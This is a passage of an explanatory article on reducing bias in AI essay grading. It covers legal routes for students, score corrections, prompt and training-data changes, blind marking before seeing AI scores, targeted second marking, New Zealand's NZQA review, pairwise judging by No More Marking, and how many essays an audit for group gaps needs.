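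Schools and public bodies are better placed to collect them. The EU's July 2026 amendment lets organizations that use high-risk AI process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It also confirms that national equality bodies can obtain companies' documentation through the authorities that supervise AI. A student who suspects a pattern could complain to an equality body, which can compare many students' results.

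In the UK, a student might not have to prove the gap. Public bodies, including state schools, must consider how their decisions affect equality. In *Bridges*, a 2020 case about facial recognition, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty because it never checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential, but the court held that this didn't excuse the police. A student could bring the same argument against a school that adopted an AI grader without testing it or asking for evidence that someone else had tested it. Winning wouldn't directly change her 38, but it could force the school to check for the gap, which she can't measure herself.

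## What makes grading with AI fairer?

The best-supported remedy is for teachers to decide on a grade before they see the AI's. The evidence comes from experiments with exam markers, though the earlier marks in those experiments came from people rather than AI. Better prompts, corrected scores and extra training essays can bring an AI grader's marks closer to human marks, but researchers haven't shown that any of them reliably closes a gap between groups of students. A school also can't tell whether a remedy has worked unless it measures the gap, which takes far more essays than one teacher has.

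### Adding back the missing points

If an AI grader is consistently too harsh, the simplest correction is to add points. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, propose having people mark a small set of essays, calculating the average difference between the human and AI scores, and adjusting all the AI's scores by that amount. They tested five downloadable models on three essay collections. On one written entirely by English learners, Llama 3.1 70B scored grammar 1.04 points too low on a scale of 1 to 5 but cohesion only 0.12 points too low, so each trait needs its own correction.

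Kucia and colleagues often needed only five or ten essays to detect that a model was too harsh, but working out how many points to add takes more essays. Their figures imply that the errors in individual grammar scores had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so a correction based on 20 essays could easily be wrong by 0.3 points. They also didn't test the corrections on new essays.

Even a perfectly estimated correction leaves a group gap where it was. Suppose a class has 80 native and 20 non-native speakers, and the AI marks the native speakers 3 points too low and the others 5 points too low. The average error is 3.4 points, so the school adds 3.4 to every mark:

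| | AI's error | After adding 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | −3 | +0.4 |
| Non-native speakers | −5 | −1.6 |
| Gap | 2 | 2 |

The marks are now right on average, but non-native speakers are still 2 points behind for equally good work. Adding 3 points for native speakers and 5 for non-native speakers would close the gap, but two identical essays would then get different marks because of who wrote them. A fluent non-native speaker whom the AI had marked correctly would get 5 points too many.

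Adding the same number to every mark doesn't undo compression either. If an AI grader halves every essay's distance from 60, so that a 68 becomes a 64, the school would have to double that distance to restore the mark. That would also double the AI's random errors, so a mark that was 3 points off would be 6 points off. In *Beyond Grading Accuracy* (2026), five of six models graded too harshly. The paper treats adding 5 percent as a temporary fix and recommends that a teaching assistant verify each score.

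### Better prompts and more varied training essays

Giving LLMs sample essays and a fuller prompt brought their scores closer to the human scores in Huang and Wilson's study. But they tested for bias among essays with equal human scores using only the best prompt, so the results can't show whether better prompts make scoring fairer for English learners.

A prompt that helps with one set of essays can also hurt with another. When Kucia and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B the full rubric, its scores on American students' essays, which were graded with a single overall score, went from 0.39 points too low to 0.05 points too low. On English learners' essays, which were graded with six separate scores, the full rubric increased the gap from 0.66 points too low to 0.83. A school with many English learners should therefore test a prompt on those students' essays before adopting it.

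One easy change teachers can make themselves is to start a new chat for each submission. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026), a study of graduate students' reports on research papers, recommends this after finding that earlier grading in the same chat can bias later marks.

A school or company can change the training set of a grader that learns from human-scored essays. In the small-sample part of Guo and colleagues' science study, training on equal numbers of answers from English learners and other students narrowed the gap between the two groups, though perhaps only by lowering the other students' scores. If there are too few real essays from a group, an LLM can write more to add to the training set.

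Badola, Zhang and Li (2026), in *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts*, tried this at ETS with essays from PERSUADE. They showed GPT-4 and GPT-4o five essays by students of one race, asked the model to guess the race, and had it write similar essays that deserved a given score. They then trained a small scoring model, DeBERTa, with and without the generated essays, which they sorted by whether the guess had been right. The table shows how far DeBERTa's average scores were above the human ones, in standard deviations:

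| Training essays | Asian | Black | Hispanic | Other | White | Largest difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real essays only | .16 | .14 | .16 | .17 | .14 | .03 |
| Plus GPT-4, right guess | .02 | .03 | .05 | .05 | .03 | .03 |
| Plus GPT-4, wrong guess | .02 | −.02 | −.02 | −.01 | −.01 | .04 |
| Plus GPT-4o, right guess | .08 | .09 | .02 | .04 | .08 | .07 |
| Plus GPT-4o, wrong guess | .05 | .00 | .02 | .06 | .05 | .06 |

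Badola and colleagues conclude that the generated essays can help to reduce bias. But the essays made DeBERTa less generous to every group, including white students, for whom the researchers had added no essays. The differences between groups were tiny to begin with and did not shrink. The test set had only 98 Asian students, so the small increases in the last column may be chance. The experiment can't show whether generated essays would help a grader that treats groups very differently.

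### Hiding who wrote the essay

Removing a student's name and background from the prompt stops the AI from responding to them directly, as models did in the Stanford experiment when they commented on the same essay under different labels. This takes almost no effort and also helps with human markers, some of whom grade the same work differently under different names.

Removing a student's name from an essay still leaves clues to the student's race in the writing. Before their main experiment, Badola and colleagues trained DeBERTa to guess a student's race from the essay alone. It was right 52.5 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for guessing "white" every time, so the clues are weak, at least for a small model. Removing the name also leaves any non-native phrasing that the AI might penalize.

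Removing too much information about the student could make the grading harsher. Kucia and colleagues told their models nothing about the writers' age, education or first language, and suspect, but didn't test, that the models therefore expected the English of an ideal native speaker. A sensible compromise is to leave out the student's name, race and family income, but include the grade level and what the assignment is meant to measure.

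### Grading before seeing the AI's score

Exam boards worried about anchoring long before AI could grade essays. *Removing the marks from examination scripts before remarking them* (Murphy, 1979) describes an experiment in which two senior examiners re-marked 200 exam scripts, half of which still carried the first examiner's marks and comments. According to the English exam board AQA (2009), hiding the marks and comments roughly doubled the differences between the first and second marks.

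*Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models* (Vidal Rodeiro, 2007) repeated the comparison with 200 English scripts, marked out of 40, and 200 Classical Greek scripts, marked out of 60. Two senior examiners re-marked each script, one with the original marks visible and the other without.

| | Average difference from the original mark | Exactly the same mark |
|---|---|---|
| English, marks hidden | 5.64 | 3% |
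| English, marks visible | 1.84 | 36% |
| Greek, marks hidden | 1.97 | 17% |
| Greek, marks visible | 0.67 | 50% |

When marking blind, the senior English examiners gave 3.2 more marks on average than the original examiners, but only about 0.7 more when they could see the original marks. Most of their disagreement with the original standard disappeared, although they were the same people marking the same set of scripts. Vidal Rodeiro points out that the first examiner's comments may also have drawn attention to things the second would have missed, so some of the extra agreement could be justified.

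The examiners marked five or six scripts an hour whether or not they could see the original marks. If the same is true of AI scores, grading an essay before seeing the AI's score would add little time for a teacher who reads the whole essay anyway, but it would take longer for one who had planned to skim it.

The strongest evidence comes from grading without AI. Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* (2026) describes a pilot with AI in British colleges and universities, where some teachers read the work and made notes before they saw the AI's feedback. The AI then used the notes to redraft its feedback. Jisc, which supports the use of technology in colleges and universities, says this preserved oversight and saved time, but it relies on participants' reports and gives no figures.

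Grading before seeing the AI's score doesn't remove the teacher's own bias, and it protects only the first grade. A teacher who then sees the AI's score may still move toward it or reject it for a bad reason. The evaluators in Ghana graded first, and their final choices were still no better with AI than without it. A school could keep both grades on record and require a reason for any change to the teacher's grade.

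Another option is for AI to write comments but never suggest a score. Mahinpei and colleagues tested such a tool at Princeton, but the teaching assistants graded without AI in both conditions, so the trial can't show whether withholding the AI's score made their grades fairer. The comments can also be unequal, as they were in the Stanford experiment.

### Sending some essays to a second marker

A school that can't afford two marks for every essay can limit second opinions to essays on which the teacher and the AI disagree. The cost depends heavily on the subject. Vidal Rodeiro sent scripts to a principal examiner if the two marks differed by more than 10 percent of the scale. Among blind re-marks, the marks differed by that much for 4 percent of the Greek scripts and 45 percent of the English ones. Essay subjects, where a second opinion is most useful, would therefore need the most extra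 marking.

The benefit of double marking may be small. In QCA's *An investigation of targeted double marking for GCSE and GCE*, double marking by selected pairs of examiners improved consistency by less than a hundredth of a mark in English and not at all in business studies. In that part of the study, the second examiner could see the first one's annotations, and fewer examiners benefited than when the scripts had no annotations. If the second marker is another AI, it should also mark without seeing the first marker's score or comments. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes an experiment that gave AI judges a randomly chosen earlier score, and concludes that such scores compromise their independence. That evidence comes from AI evaluation in general, not from schoolwork.

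The rule for choosing which essays people review also determines which errors they can find. *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends accepting the AI's decision when it gives full credit and having people mark partly correct or ambiguous answers. This protects students from harsh marking. But if the AI wrongly gave full credit more often to one group, nobody would check those answers.

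New Zealand has the most developed version of these checks. Its qualifications authority, NZQA, began using AI to mark a national writing test in May 2026. People blind-mark about 30 percent of the scripts: those that the AI flags as uncertain or unsafe, some with very high or low scores, and about 10,000 near the pass mark. NZQA commissioned an independent review, *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review* (Dong and Darr, 2026), which compared the AI's marks with the human marks by gender, ethnicity and socioeconomic background and found no substantial extra bias.

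Human markers scored Pacific students 0.07 to 0.12 points below other students on a scale of 0 to 4, depending on the question. The AI scored them 0.10 to 0.16 points below, widening the gap by 20 to 38 percent. It also widened the gaps for Māori students and for students facing more socioeconomic barriers. Dong and Darr are right that these increases were small, each less than 0.06 points, but they occurred on every question for all three groups.

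It is unclear whether the same is true of all students, because people marked mainly scripts that the AI had difficulty scoring or placed near the pass mark. Dong and Darr suggest adding a random sample, which would fix this. If people mark that sample blind, the average difference from the AI's scores is a fair estimate for all the scripts, as in ordinary survey statistics. Dong and Darr also suggest that people might review the AI's scores near the pass mark instead of marking blind, because agreement there is high. That would save effort, but the English exam results suggest that agreement would rise once people saw the AI's scores, even if the AI got worse.

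### Teachers and AI judging pairs of essays

No More Marking, a British company, avoids asking for a score at all. Its judges see two pieces of writing and choose the better one, and software combines thousands of these choices into a scale. A common formula for doing this is

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b))

where a and b are the two essays' positions on the scale. If A is one unit above B, a judge should choose it about 73 percent of the time. The software finds the positions that best fit all the choices. A harsh judge can't lower everyone's marks, because a judge has to choose one essay from every pair.

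No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* reports a 2025 assessment of about 70,000 pieces of writing by students in Years 7 to 9 at 177 UK secondary schools. Teachers made 133,983 choices, and the AI agreed with 83 percent of them. The company puts agreement between two people at about 85 percent. It says that all the really big disagreements were human errors, and it attributes most of those to teachers' bias over handwriting. If so, AI could help students whose handwriting is messy. The company recommends that AI make 90 percent of the choices and teachers 10 percent.

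No More Marking's *Solving marking at scale!* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the company had used the method on nearly half a million pieces of writing and hadn't found a major disagreement in which it thought the AI judge was wrong. It had found that before the judging, when AI transcribes the handwriting, it sometimes improves the writing and so gives a student credit for sense that wasn't on the page. A teacher commenting on the article said their school planned to limit AI to half of the choices for young children, partly because the staff had seen too little of the students' writing to judge the year group's progress.

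No More Marking sells this service and reported these results itself. The company decides which side was wrong in a disagreement, and it measures the size of disagreements on a scale that comes mostly from the AI's choices. It also reports no results by student group. If the AI judged English learners' essays as though they were 10 points worse, and the teachers were perfectly fair, a mix of 90% AI and 10% teacher judgments would still place those essays about 9 points too low.

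The company may already have much of the data to check this. If schools supply students' language status, it could look at pairs of essays where only one writer is an English learner and compare how often teachers and the AI prefer that writer's essay. With more than 130,000 choices by teachers, even a modest difference should be visible.

### How many essays it takes to find a gap

To look for a gap, a school has people blind-mark a sample of essays from two groups and compares the AI's average error in each. The formula used in Sofia's case gives the number it needs from each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap:

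2 × (2.8 × s ÷ g)²

where g is the size of the gap and s is the standard deviation of the differences between AI and human scores. Kucia and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 70B on American students' essays, scored from 1 to 6, imply an s of about 0.86. The last column assumes the 2007 examiners' pace of five or six scripts an hour. Short essays would take less.

| Gap | Share of scale | Essays from each group | Time to mark both groups |
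|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 10% | 46 | 17 hours |
| 0.25 points | 5% | 186 | 68 hours |
| 0.1 points | 2% | 1,160 | 425 hours |

Most of the gaps researchers have measured are 1 to 7 percent of the scale, so the bottom two rows are the realistic ones.

One classroom is much too small. In a class of 30 with six English learners, the smallest gap that a teacher would have an 80 percent chance of detecting is

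2.8 × 0.86 × √(1/6 + 1/24) ≈ 1.1 points

or more than a fifth of the scale. If the true gap were 0.25 points against English learners, the teacher would have only about a 10 percent chance of finding a significant difference. In about one class in four, the AI would even seem to favor the English learners. Marking ten essays by each student would help less than it seems, because the AI may misread the same student in the same way each time, and there would still be only six English learners.

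A large school could reach the sample size in the middle row by choosing 186 essays from each group. If it drew essays at random instead, and a fifth of its students were English learners, it would need about 580 in total. A small school could pool its results with others that use the same grader, prompt and rubric.

The calculation is optimistic in some ways. To measure the conditional group gap, the school also has to control for the human mark, or compression could look like bias. If it compares ten pairs of groups, it has about a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the tests are independent. A result that isn't significant doesn't show that the grader is unbiased, so a school that finds a gap of 0.1 points with a margin of error of 0.3 should report both numbers.

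### What to settle before buying

NZQA commissioned one review before it put its AI marker into use and another afterward, which is a good example for schools and districts. OpRaise recommends that each institution test the exact system on its own assessments before adopting it, and then keep monitoring it. Changing either the prompt or the model calls for a new test.

For every essay, a school needs a record of the AI's original score, the model version and prompt, and the teacher's final grade. If the software overwrites the AI's score when a teacher changes it, nobody can later tell whether teachers were correcting bias or adding it. The software contract should give the school these records in a form it can analyze and allow it to share them with an independent researcher.

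Teachers also need to be able to override the AI without a manager counting it against them, because a school that treats overrides as inefficiency gives them a reason to leave wrong scores alone. No study described here has tested whether protecting teachers in this way makes grades fairer, and overrides can make decisions worse, as they seem to have done in Ghana. Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) quotes one of the researchers behind the Greek experiment as saying that whether human oversight works "tends to get assumed instead of being tested".

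If a school uses every hour the AI saves to cut its budget, it has no time left for checking the AI's grading. Auditing for a gap of 0.25 points would take about 68 hours of marking, or roughly seven hours per school if ten schools shared the work. The district or the company could pay for those hours. Otherwise, the audit will probably either fall to teachers in their own time or not happen.
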